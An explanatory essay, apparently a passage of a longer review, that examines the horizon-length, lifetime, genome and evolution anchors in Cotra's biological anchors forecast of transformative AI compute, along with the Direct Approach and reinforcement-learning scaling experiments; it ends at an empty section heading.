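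The weakest step is the assumption that judging a learner takes as long as a generation. Cotra points out that many animals can learn things their ancestors never encountered. Dogs learn over months to guide blind people or find drugs, and crows can apparently reason their way through a puzzle. She infers that hundreds of millions of generations of selection shaped the brain's structure, its motivation and attention, and the course of childhood for efficient learning. That is plausible, but selection gave feedback once per generation because it works through survival and reproduction, and this would have been so even if a test of learning ability took ten minutes.

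A researcher can run the ten-minute test. Cotra does something similar when she gives her video-game agent a horizon of one hour. She also says that evolution's feedback was often very noisy, which by her definition makes evolution's effective horizon longer than one generation. Setting H to one generation therefore already assumes that engineers can design a less noisy test than evolution's. If they can, it is hard to see why their test should still last a generation.

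The argument is stronger for abilities that take a long time to show, such as becoming an expert in a new field over a year or knowing when to abandon a line of research. A short test may miss these, in which case a generation is a rough but reasonable guess for the episode length.

AI Futures Project argues that abilities requiring long episodes are hard to train for practical reasons. A company can have a model predict a billion words but not finish a billion video games, partly because that many games don't exist and playing them at ten hours each would take ten billion hours. Cotra's video-game agent would need 65 billion hours of play. She assumes in her forecast that compute is the constraint, but for long episodes, a shortage of good environments could limit training first.

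Cotra also describes two forms that long-horizon training might take. Many copies of an agent could live together in rich simulated worlds for several subjective years, competing and cooperating for reward, which might select for general intelligence as human social life may have done. Alternatively, a model could spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel and get feedback only on the result. She suggests the attempt might take a few hours of real time. Fitting three subjective years into three hours means running the model about 9,000 times faster than a person.

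### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra lists several ways researchers might avoid these long episodes. One is to let people judge an action before its consequences arrive. Small children mostly want immediate approval, but adults can approve of homework and tooth-brushing, which benefit the child years later. Engineers can do the same by training a model to imitate experts or by rewarding it for actions that experts rate highly. If predicting approval takes a much smaller network than earning it, a small number of human judgments is enough to train a second model, like the one in the customer-service example, to rate the main model's actions as often as necessary.

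Feedback from judges is only as good as their understanding of the task. Adults know that brushing teeth prevents decay, but nobody can reliably tell which early steps in a research programme will lead to a discovery. When the judges are wrong, their ratings are biased feedback, which is one of the things that makes H longer by Cotra's definition.

Another way is to build long decisions out of short steps. Someone deciding whether to sell a company might reason that there is no obvious way to find more customers, so the company isn't worth that much, so the offer is good. Each step takes seconds. A model could learn such steps individually and chain them together. Engineers could then train it to produce the final answer directly, so that the next round of reasoning starts from a higher level. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned in roughly this way, by searching through many possible moves and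 then training on the results. Errors can build up over a long chain of reasoning, though, and business decisions have no equivalent of Go's definite winner to check the reasoning against.

Skills may also carry over from short tasks to long ones without special effort. In Cotra's example, a large enough model that practises on sums of increasing length will probably learn the actual rules of arithmetic, because that is the most natural way to get all the sums right, and those rules work for numbers of any length. She adds that people plan for periods much longer than a generation, which evolution can hardly have trained them to do directly.

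AI Futures Project similarly notes that Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years, one stage at a time, by programming, raising money and hiring people, and changed the plan when something failed. If long projects mostly require memory, organisation and the ability to learn the next skill, a model that has these for a one-year project may need little more for a ten-year one. This is a good reason to doubt that training episodes must be as long as the projects. It is less clear how a model would get these abilities, which humans got partly from evolution, according to AI Futures Project.

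Some work consists of short tasks. Cotra mentions venture capitalists, who assess one company after another, and lawyers and doctors, who often deal with a fresh problem in a limited time. A model could do these parts of the job and leave the long professional relationships to people. In other cases, the agent acts only at the beginning but the results take years. Training then requires simulating the environment over those years but running the agent for only a short time. This takes much less compute than running the agent throughout if the environment takes little compute to simulate.

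She expected these methods to need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, and thought it more plausible that they would bring H down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her model keeps the probabilities of the three ranges fixed over time, although she says a more accurate version would shift them towards shorter horizons.

### When a task mixes short and long skills

Most tasks require several skills that are exercised over different lengths of time. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game, and strategy over the whole game. A language model has to get the next word's grammar right and also keep a character's name the same to the end of a novel. A single H must therefore be some kind of average, which depends heavily on how much practice the model needs on long episodes.

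Cotra illustrates this with an agent that has a complicated body. Learning to move at all is hard, but the agent finds out almost immediately whether a movement worked, so the horizon is one timestep. Once it can move, it gets a reward only if it keeps going left for 10,000 timesteps. That lesson has a long horizon but is very simple. If N data points go to learning to move and M go to learning the direction, then

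H = (N × 1 + M × 10^4) / (N + M)

If one data point in a million is about direction, H is 1.01 timesteps and the long skill adds almost nothing. At one in 10,000, H is about 2. At one in 100, H is 101, and the long skill accounts for nearly all the compute. The long skill uses most of the compute roughly when its share of the data exceeds one divided by its horizon. For a skill with a one-year horizon, trained alongside skills with a one-second horizon, that threshold is one data point in 32 million, so even a very small share of long examples can account for most of the compute.

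Cotra reports that researchers disagree about the mixture for a transformative model. Some expect prediction to account for nearly all of the training compute, because a model that has learned to predict what comes next would need very little further training. Others expect that perhaps 1% or 10% of the data must come from long episodes. If those episodes last a year, a 1% share is enough to raise H to nearly four days.

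The remaining view is that short practice helps with longer skills, but only partly, so that the amount of data needed falls with each step up in length. Cotra models this with ten timescales, from 1 second to 1e9 seconds (32 years), each ten times longer than the one before. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next, and so on. The longest timescale takes whatever remains after nine steps. The average is

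H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 100(1 − q)² + … + 10^8 × (1 − q)^8] + 10^9 × (1 − q)^9

She gives the results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, and the same formula gives the other two rows here:

| q | Share of data at 32 years | H | Part of H from the 32-year data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days | 89% |
| 0.8 | 0.00005% | 15 minutes | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.0000001% | 9 seconds | 11% |

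Even at q = 0.8, more than half of H comes from the one data point in two million that lasts 32 years. The 32-year upper limit is somewhat arbitrary. Lowering it to 1e8 seconds, or about three years, reduces H from 4.4 years to about 200 days at q = 0.2 and halves it at q = 0.8.

If q is above 0.9, the amount of data needed falls more than tenfold each time the horizon grows tenfold, so each longer timescale adds less to the training compute and H stays at a few seconds. If q is below 0.9, most of the compute comes from the longest timescales. Nobody knew the value of q for a transformative task in 2020, and Cotra had no way to measure it. She began her investigation expecting long episodes to dominate and ended it very uncertain. She thought different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to.

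### Does the horizon belong to the task or to the training data?

Shah and Kokotajlo argued about this online after Cotra posted her draft. Kokotajlo was impressed by how much GPT-3 had learned with a very short horizon, and thought people might have a short one too, perhaps about a second, since the brain updates all the time. Shah called this a type error because, in his view, the horizon is a property of the task someone wants the model to do, and GPT-3 can do many tasks with different horizons.

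Shah put GPT-3's longest possible horizon at 2,048 tokens, the most text it could take in at once, or about seven minutes of reading. Its 300 billion training tokens amounted to more than 100 million examples of that length. GPT-3's success on some tasks that take a few minutes was therefore consistent with Cotra's framework, and was not evidence that a one-second horizon is enough for every task.

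Kokotajlo replied by quoting Cotra, who measures H in subjective seconds per sample and multiplies it by the number of samples. This makes H a property of a training run. Shah accepted that her definition could mean this. He thought the two readings agreed in her report because she imagines training one model for one transformative task, so the samples are attempts at that task. The readings differ when engineers first train a model on ordinary text and then adapt it.

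Shah still wanted H to describe the task, because a forecaster should expect a good summariser earlier than a good personal assistant, even if both start from the same pretrained model. He saw no other input in the formula that could represent this difference.

Early in the exchange, Kokotajlo had said that a short average episode length still leaves room for a good deal of long practice, such as making plans and carrying them out over several days. Shah agreed, and recalled once making a similar argument to Cotra that nearly all the computation could go into predicting text, with a negligible amount left for adapting the model to the long task. That argument was an important reason for the weight he put on short horizons.

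By the end, their probabilities were not far apart. Kokotajlo put 50% on short horizons, 20% on medium and 10% on long, while Shah put 30%, 40% and 10%. With all the probability on short horizons, Shah's version of the model gave a median date of 2041, about ten years earlier than before, and Kokotajlo's gave 2031. Both had also changed some of Cotra's other inputs, and those changes accounted for at least ten years of the difference between their dates.

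Kokotajlo is right to read H as an average when calculating how much compute a training run needs. The formula multiplies every data point by H, so if H were the length of the final task, the formula would count each word of pretraining as an attempt at a months-long project. But to predict whether the finished model can do the project, a forecaster also has to know how much practice on long episodes the task requires after pretraining. Shah wanted H to capture this difference between tasks.

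## What totals come out, and how do they compare with estimates taken from biology?

Once H has a value, every factor in Cotra's formula has one, and their product is the training total. At 3e14 parameters, her scaling law requires about 6.5e14 data points. A model that performs 1e16 FLOP per subjective second therefore needs 6.5e30 FLOP for each second of horizon. The medians of her three horizon ranges give these totals:

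- Short horizon: 32 seconds × 6.5e30 ≈ 2e32 FLOP
- Medium horizon: 32,000 seconds (8.8 hours) × 6.5e30 ≈ 2e35 FLOP
- Long horizon: 3.2e7 seconds (a year) × 6.5e30 ≈ 2e38 FLOP

Cotra reports lower medians of about 1e31, 3e34 and 1e38. She gave each input a probability distribution, and the product of several central values is generally not the median of the product. Suppose two independent factors are each 100 with 60% probability and 1 with 40% probability. Both medians are 100, and their product is 10,000. But both factors are 100 only 36% of the time, so the median of the product is 100.

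The spacing of her medians is harder to explain. The horizons rise a thousandfold from one range to the next and almost nothing else changes, so the totals should rise a thousandfold too, but hers rise about 3,000-fold. Epoch AI's visual guide gives medians of 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37, which rise about 300-fold. An exact thousandfold spacing around the shared middle value would give 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37. The outer medians in both sets differ from these values by a factor of about three, which moves a forecast date by roughly two years on Cotra's trends.

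All of these totals were far out of reach in 2020. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, 1e31 FLOP would have cost $100 trillion, about a year of world economic output.

### A human lifetime

The simplest biological estimate treats growing up as a training run. Cotra assumes that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the brain performs

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

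in that time. This is only ten times the 1e23 FLOP that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, the most compute-intensive training run of 2019. She thinks that even someone who accepts the lifetime as the right anchor should raise the estimate about a thousandfold, to 1e27.

Her main reason is the amount of experience that AI systems already need. GPT-3's training amounted to about 100 human lifetimes, OpenAI Five's to about 200 and AlphaStar's to about 10,000, and none of them came close to transforming the economy. A model may also need extra compute to learn what babies inherit from evolution, such as a readiness to recognise faces.

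She also draws on Paul Christiano's comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. Artefacts tend to use 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run than the natural version and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. A brain's FLOP/s is like the energy used to run an artefact, while the computation of a whole childhood is more like the cost of making one, so the childhood figure calls for a larger adjustment.

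These reasons overlap, since needing 10,000 lifetimes of practice is part of why a network takes so much computation to make. Cotra calls the factor of a thousand somewhat arbitrary, and these reasons don't determine it. The amount GPT-3 read would by itself suggest a factor of 100, and the amount AlphaStar practiced would suggest 10,000. Her distribution has a long tail towards higher values, in case a thousand lifetimes of brain computation turns out to be too little.

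The lifetime total is hard to reconcile with her neural-network formula. A model running at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would use 1e27 FLOP in 1e11 seconds. Fitting 6.5e14 data points into that time would leave less than a fifth of a millisecond for each. Either the model learns from far less data than the scaling law predicts, or it is much smaller.

Cotra considers a smaller model the more plausible route. It might run at 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, have about as many parameters, and learn from data points lasting 1 to 10 seconds. Her formula then gives between 1e23 and 7e25 FLOP. She thought such a small model was quite unlikely to be enough, because engineers would have to design something much more efficient than the brain. Mistral Large 4 runs at about 5e11 FLOP per subjective second, which is within her range, so the route looks less far-fetched than it did in 2020.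 However, a model that needs little compute to run isn't necessarily transformative.

### Ruling out compute that developers could already afford

Even after the thousandfold increase, the lifetime distribution gives a substantial probability that a training run no larger than AlphaStar's would have been enough to produce a model that would transform the economy. Cotra thinks this is implausible. AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train, and many companies could have spent $30 million to $1 billion on such a model, yet nobody had trained one. She adds that if so little compute were enough, AI's annual economic value would jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, with few intermediate steps.

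She therefore reduces the low end of every distribution. Requirements below 1e23 FLOP get zero probability, and those above 1e27 keep all of theirs. Between these limits, the share kept rises linearly with the order of magnitude, so a requirement of 1e25 keeps half its probability. She then rescales each distribution to add up to 100%.

This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution and moves its median from 1e27 to 1e28. It removes about 10% of the short-horizon distribution and less than 5% of each of the others. Cotra also gives less weight to a hypothesis that loses a lot of probability this way.

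The argument is reasonable, but it depends on companies knowing how to train a transformative model. Cotra counts an amount of compute as enough if researchers could train such a model with it after two to five years of trying. A training method that needed little compute could therefore have been within reach in 2020 even though nobody had found it. Her gradual cut between 1e23 and 1e27 allows for this to some extent, but her complete cut below 1e23 doesn't.

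The cut-off also has to move as developers train larger models. Epoch AI made a similar adjustment in its 2023 interactive forecasting model, using 1e25 FLOP as the size of the largest training run to date. That is a hundred times AlphaStar's compute, before counting any improvement in algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, has grown faster than Cotra expected. Repeating her adjustment today would remove more of the lifetime distribution.

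### The genome

Evolution selected among genomes, which are compact instructions for growing a brain and don't specify every synapse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 7.5e8 bytes, and the genome anchor assumes that a transformative model needs one parameter per byte. Cotra keeps the brain-based F of 1e16 and the same scaling law. For H, she uses a range from 1 to 32 years, averaging about 5, because evolution's feedback came once per generation.

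The scaling law gives 1,700 × (7.5e8)^0.8, or about 2.1e10 data points, and the total is

1e16 FLOP/s × 1.6e8 seconds × 2.1e10 ≈ 3e34 FLOP

Her stated median is 3e33, a tenth of this product.

On one reading of the hypothesis, researchers could quickly design a network with so few parameters. Cotra is quite sceptical, because each parameter would have to take part in more than ten million operations per second, compared with about 30 in her neural-network anchors. If such designs were easy to find, researchers would already have used them to save compute. No one knows whether SGD could search such a compact space effectively, either.

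She finds another reading more convincing, in which the network could be an ordinary one with 3e14 parameters and the genome would only indicate how many of its data points have to be long. About 2.1e10 of the 6.5e14 data points would be long, or one in 30,000. If the long ones last five years each and the rest last seconds, H averages about an hour and a half, which falls in her medium range.

Cotra's main evidence against either reading is that the video-game agent doesn't exist, though it would have cost only about $2 million to train under the genome hypothesis. That figure assumes one data point per parameter, but the scaling law behind the 3e33 total requires 28 per parameter for a model of this size. Applying that law raises the training cost to about $77 million, not far below the $200 million under the neural-network anchors. The agent's absence is therefore much weaker evidence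 against the genome anchor than she thought.

### Evolution

The evolution anchor counts the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Cotra dates that to about 600 million years ago, when animals split from the rest of the eukaryotes, and rounds the time since then to 1e16 seconds.

To estimate how much computation was going on at any moment, she looks at animals alive today. There are between 1e20 and 1e22 nematodes. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she assumes 10,000 FLOP/s per worm. At 1e21 worms, that comes to 1e25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each contribute almost as much, but humans were rare or absent for nearly the whole period. She therefore takes the nematode as the typical ancestor:

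1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

The distribution around this figure has a long tail towards lower values, since researchers could probably improve on evolution. Animal populations were as large as their surroundings could support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival was also a very noisy test of intelligence. On this estimate, AlphaStar's whole training run used as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution, which makes it hard to believe that modern training methods are no more efficient than natural selection.

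Cotra still leaves the centre of the distribution at 1e41, partly because the estimate may be too low in other ways. For example, simulating the DNA of the simplest ancestors could take more compute than simulating their few neurons.

### Does the evolution total leave out the environment?

Animals evolved in a world with weather, food, predators and other animals. Rerunning evolution on a computer would mean simulating some version of that world, and Cotra adds nothing for it. Nuño Sempere made this objection in 2022. In a review of criticisms of the anchor, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list several attempts to estimate the missing cost, and the results could hardly be further apart:

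- Sempere's estimates add between 5e27 and at least 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 1e41. The lower figure matches the cost of running one copy of the video game Minecraft for 1e16 seconds, in a world that could not hold 1e21 animals.
- Ege Erdil converts the energy the Earth receives from the Sun into computation, using the physical minimum energy per operation, and gets 1e45.
- A blogger called meanderingmoose estimates 1e60 for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

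The estimates differ so much because they measure different things. A molecular simulation would reproduce everything that happened, but intelligence might also evolve in a much cruder simulated world. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the crudest world that would be enough, and gave up. They also came to think the search missed the point of the anchor, which is to rely on what evolution did instead of guesses about what might have worked.

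One reply is that the budget is already enormous. Giving the environment as much compute as the brains would only double the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that 1e25 FLOP/s is about 2e12 FLOP/s for every ten-metre square, enough to run a fairly detailed physics simulation in each. This works if the animals in a square can share a simulation. If each nematode needs its own detailed surroundings, the same budget provides only 10,000 FLOP/s per worm. Giving every worm 1e11 FLOP/s instead would raise the total to 1e48 FLOP.

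Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, points out that the animals would also need simulated bodies with senses and limbs. She thinks simulating the environment could take a significant share of the compute, but she doesn't expect it to delay transformative AI, because virtual-reality technology is already good.

Ahuja and Schmidt also revise Erdil's estimate. Because no animal computes at the physical limit, they use the efficiency of the human brain or body and get upper bounds of 6e40 and 2e40, slightly below Cotra's figure. These bounds look too low for their method. The Earth receives about 1.7e17 watts of sunlight. At the brain's efficiency, 1e15 FLOP/s for about 20 watts, that energy would support nearly 1e47 FLOP over 1e16 seconds, more than a million times either bound. Unless they counted only a tiny part of the sunlight, their revision does not justify lowering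 the anchor.

Erdil also objects that intelligent life may be a very rare result of evolution. Only planets where it appeared have anyone to make the estimate, so its appearance on Earth doesn't show that one run of evolution would usually be enough. This objection would remain even if simulating the environment took no compute. By Ahuja and Schmidt's account, rarity of this kind could add up to six orders of magnitude to the compute estimate.

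This objection doesn't change the overall forecast much. Cotra gives the evolution anchor a 10% weight, and Epoch AI reports that her model gives about a 78% chance of transformative AI before 2100. Even if the evolution anchor never became affordable, that figure would fall by at most ten percentage points. The objection matters more to people who treat evolution's total as an upper bound and argue that this much compute would almost certainly be enough.

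### Six totals and their weights

| Hypothesis | Product of central values (FLOP) | Stated median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e27, after the thousandfold increase | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 2e32 | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e34 | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 2e35 | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 2e38 | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of them | – | above the evolution anchor | 10% |

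Some summaries swap two of the weights. Epoch AI's visual guide gives 15% to short horizons and 20% to long ones, and the AI safety organisation CeSIA repeats these figures in its textbook. The table follows Cotra's own report.

She starts with the long-horizon hypothesis, which she calls a naive default that errs on the conservative side. It assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, ordinary data requirements, and no way to shorten the episodes. She gives an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. She could understand someone saying one third, but not much less. She raises her estimate to 90% for the evolution anchor or anything requiring less compute, and thinks 75% would also be defensible.

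The medium range gets the most weight because it requires only a moderate reduction in episode length. If learning to learn would otherwise take episodes of several months, human feedback and skills carried over from shorter tasks might plausibly shorten them a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Reaching the short range would require a reduction of 100,000-fold or more. When the hypotheses are ordered from least to most compute, their cumulative weight passes 50% within the medium range, so 3e34 FLOP is a fair single-number summary of the mixture.

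If all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had reached the age of 32, together they would have performed at most 1e35 FLOP. The medium-horizon total is about a third of that figure, the long-horizon total is a thousand times that figure, and the evolution total is a million times that figure.

Time, as well as money, limits training runs of this size, because training steps must happen one after another and each takes some minimum time. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts the resulting limit at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP for modern GPU set-ups. The short-horizon median is within this range, while the medium-horizon median exceeds it by a factor of at least 300. Developers might get past the limit by using different chip networks or processing more data in parallel. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed.

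### How biological are the neural-network anchors?

Cotra calls all six hypotheses biological anchors. Epoch AI points out that the three neural-network anchors don't correspond to any biological process, and suggests reading them as estimates of what it would take to train a model as good as the brain. The numbers behind these three still come largely from biology. F is the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by ten, a factor that comes from comparing artefacts with organs. P follows from F. The long horizon comes from the length of animal generations, and the medium horizon gets its high weight because it is a shortened version of the long one. Only the scaling law, the ratio of computation to parameters and the lower end of the short horizon's range come from machine learning.

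The neural-network totals are more sensitive to the brain estimate than the totals taken from biology. If the brain performs 1e14 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, the lifetime and genome totals fall tenfold, while the neural-network totals fall about 63-fold because they scale with F to the power of about 1.8. The evolution total changes only if the same error affects the estimate for nematodes.

Agreement between the anchors is weak evidence that their estimates are right. The genome and medium-horizon medians are within a factor of ten of each other, but both use the same F and the same scaling law. The medians are close because the genome anchor has far fewer parameters but much longer episodes, and these two differences happen to nearly cancel out.

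If we replace the brain-based figures with Mistral Large 4's and assume 20 data points per parameter, the totals for the three median horizons are about 2e25, 2e28 and 2e31 FLOP.

### A bound with no brain in it

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model whose work an expert could not tell apart from a person's. They use no quantities from biology. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* calls their method the Direct Approach because it gets the compute requirement directly from scaling laws.

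The method depends on a game that Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains with bags of marbles. A judge who has studied marbles made by a person and marbles made by an AI draws marbles from an unlabelled bag until 90% sure who made them. The more marbles this takes, the better the AI's imitation. For a language model, the marbles are tokens of scientific writing. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, Barnett and Besiroglu treat the model as equal to a scientist at that work.

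A scaling law connects this game to compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments gave the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and this α is not the exponent in Cotra's formula. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

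The difference L − E measures how much evidence each token gives a judge that the writer is a machine. A perfectly rational judge who starts undecided needs about 2.2/(L − E) tokens to become 90% sure. Real judges are slower, so the method multiplies that token count by a slowdown factor.

By default, Epoch AI uses a central text length of about 21,000 tokens and a median slowdown factor of 53. A perfect judge would then need about 400 tokens, so L − E has to fall to about 0.0055. With DeepMind's constants, the model that achieves this with the least compute has about 2e15 parameters and trains on about 2e18 tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training takes about 3e34 FLOP.

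This happens to equal Cotra's medium-horizon median, but small changes in the inputs change the result enormously. In this formula, making the text ten times longer multiplies the compute by about three million. When Convergence Analysis tried a tenfold increase in Epoch AI's interactive model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2033 to 2057. When they assumed that human judges are only two to five times slower than a perfect one, the median moved to 2076. Epoch AI's page now gives 2029 as the default median.

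The scaling law is also uncertain. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that the original formula didn't fit it well. Their corrected constants lower the example above from 3e34 to less than 1e32 FLOP. Using a different version of the model, Convergence Analysis found a smaller drop in the median requirement, from 1e36 to 1e34. Either way, the method extends the law to models around 100,000 times larger than those DeepMind used to fit it.

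Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound because a model might do excellent science without writing like a scientist, or transform the economy in some other way. A judge might also recognise the model by a harmless habit of style unrelated to its ability. Epoch AI therefore moves the whole distribution towards 1e25 FLOP by reducing each value's distance from it, in orders of magnitude, by two sevenths. A requirement of 3e34 FLOP becomes about 6e31.

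The bound holds only if text that looks right is evidence of the ability to do the work. A paper reports an experiment in a few thousand words, and a judge who sees only those words can't tell whether the experiment happened. The method also assumes that each word depends on a limited amount of earlier text, so it may miss rare mistakes that ruin a long project but hardly affect the average loss. The Direct Approach has no H, but the length of text that the judge reads plays a similar role and is just as hard to choose.

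## Do longer episodes really require more training data?

Cotra's formula assumes that a horizon ten times longer requires ten times more training compute, whatever the task or model size. Her Atari example with blank screens shows the rule can hold, but in 2020 she had no experiment that measured it.

### Why a late reward is a noisy signal

Most systems that learn from rewards use some form of policy gradient. The agent makes a series of choices and receives a reward. The algorithm then changes the parameters slightly to make all of those choices more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was low. If a thousand choices led to one reward and only three of them mattered, the other 997 adjustments are noise, which cancels out only when the algorithm averages over many attempts.

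Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) give an upper limit on this noise in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. The gradient estimate from one attempt is the reward multiplied by a sum with one random term per action. These terms average zero and are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the number of actions. If the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the gradient estimate is at most a constant times the number of actions. Averaging over several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts, so if each attempt is ten times longer, an equally good estimate may require ten times as many.

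Wei and colleagues also measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (swinging a rod upright) and HalfCheetah (making a two-legged figure run), which gave a single reward at the end of each attempt. They used the noise scale, which is roughly the number of attempts a batch needs before the signal outweighs the noise. When they lengthened the attempts from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah.

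This is steeper than Cotra's rule, in which longer episodes take more compute only because each one lasts longer. Here, when episodes became 40 times longer, the algorithm also needed about 28 to 41 times as many of them to get an equally clean gradient, so each update took more than a thousand times as many actions.

Those figures are for one type of algorithm, and others are less affected. Many systems add a critic, a second network that predicts the coming reward, so the algorithm can judge an action by how much it improves the prediction instead of waiting for the outcome. In HalfCheetah, the critic lowered the noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons, but errors in its predictions also made the average gradient point in a slightly wrong direction, which more data can't fix. An older improvement is to stop crediting actions with rewards that came before them. According to *Sample Efficient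 Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019), the variance then no longer depends on the horizon. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, because there are no earlier rewards to leave out.

Evolution strategies also keep noise from adding up with each action, because they make random changes to the parameters, run the whole attempt, and keep the changes that scored well. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) makes this argument but cautions that long tasks can still be harder for these methods, since rewards may become rarer or distinguish less well between good and bad attempts.

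A 2018 conjecture held that the number of episodes the best possible algorithm needs grows in proportion to the horizon, even when the total reward per episode has a fixed cap. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) disproved it by showing that the number need only grow with the logarithm of the horizon. Because each episode is still longer, total experience grows slightly faster than the horizon, which is close to what Cotra assumed. But the result covers problems with a limited list of possible situations, and the number of episodes rises steeply with the length of that list. It also shows only what is possible in principle, so it provides little evidence about a network that learns from video or text.

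### An experiment that changes only the horizon

Jacob Hilton, who had worked out what Chinchilla meant for Cotra's forecast, tested the horizon assumption with two colleagues at OpenAI in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023). They first needed a measure of performance that improves smoothly with compute, and game scores often don't. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to reach 15 or 20.

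They therefore measured performance in units of compute. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same score. Suppose two networks both score 12, and reaching 12 takes at least 1e15 FLOP. Both then have an intrinsic performance of 1e15 FLOP, even if one took far more compute to train. With this measure, learning curves that had looked irregular followed a power law in the number of parameters and environment interactions.

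They trained agents in three kinds of environment:

- three video games from a collection called Procgen, each in an easy and a hard mode, for 200 million interactions
- a one-against-one version of Dota 2, for 14 to 83 billion interactions
- a digit-labelling task, in which the agent sees a random handwritten digit at each step and immediately gets a reward of 1 for the right label or 0 for a wrong one

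The digit task let them change only the horizon. Their algorithm credited each reward to all earlier actions, with discount rate γ. They set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) and varied the horizon length, h, from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is zero and only the label that earned the reward gets credit. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and labels from hundreds of steps earlier still get some credit.

Each digit is independent of the one before, so all of this extra credit is misplaced. The task is no harder at h = 256 than at h = 1. The only difference is that the algorithm has to separate the effect of each action from the rewards for many later ones, as it would in a task with a truly long horizon.

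The expected amount of noise follows from the discount rate. The later rewards add a variance of γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ and so on, times the variance of a single reward. This series adds up to (h + 1/h − 2)/4, which is 0 at h = 1, 3.5 at h = 16 and 63.5 at h = 256. Apart from the shortest horizons, it is almost a straight line. The task's own noise, which doesn't depend on h, comes on top. An algorithm can compensate for twice the variance by using batches twice as large, so the number of samples should follow the same line:

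samples = a + b × h

Hilton and colleagues counted how many interactions each network needed to label 99% of the digits correctly. The counts closely followed a straight line when plotted against the horizon length h, though the fit was worse for larger networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the networks needed less data as h increased, probably because of a poorly tuned setting.

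### When the fixed part dominates

The constants a and b depend on the task, the network and the target level of performance. Suppose that a is 2 million and b is 20,000, numbers invented for illustration:

| Horizon h | Samples needed | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 million | – |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 4 million | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 22 million | 5.5 times |
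| 10,000 | 202 million | 9.2 times |

The two parts are equal when h = a/b = 100. Well below that, a longer horizon adds almost nothing to the data requirement, and well above it, Cotra's rule is nearly right. But measuring the requirement at h = 1 and multiplying by 10,000 to estimate it at h = 10,000 would give 20 billion samples, a hundred times too many.

The same could happen in her forecast. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the two parts are equal at a horizon of one hour. Going from her short median of 32 seconds to her long median of a year then multiplies the data by about 9,000 instead of a million. If prices and algorithms follow her trends, this delays the forecast by about 16 years instead of 25.

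Nobody knows where the two parts are equal for a realistic task. Hilton and colleagues say their result supports and refines Cotra's assumption, since the requirement eventually becomes proportional to the horizon, but they doubt that the fixed part is ever negligible in practice. Their other environments suggest that the requirement can vary enormously between tasks. To use compute efficiently, a model of the same size has to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on digits with h = 1. An earlier study of generative models found a factor of only about 20 between small images and text. A longer horizon is a plausible reason for the factor of 2,000, but Dota 2 differs from labelling digits in almost every other way too.

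When a reader asked whether the results should raise or lower the long-horizon estimates, Hilton answered that it depended on what the reader had expected. The fixed part lowers the compute requirement compared with a simple proportional rule, but the experiment left out sparse rewards, which could raise the requirement again. The results also make the neural-network anchors somewhat more credible, and giving those anchors more weight could move a forecast in either direction.

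### When rewards are rare

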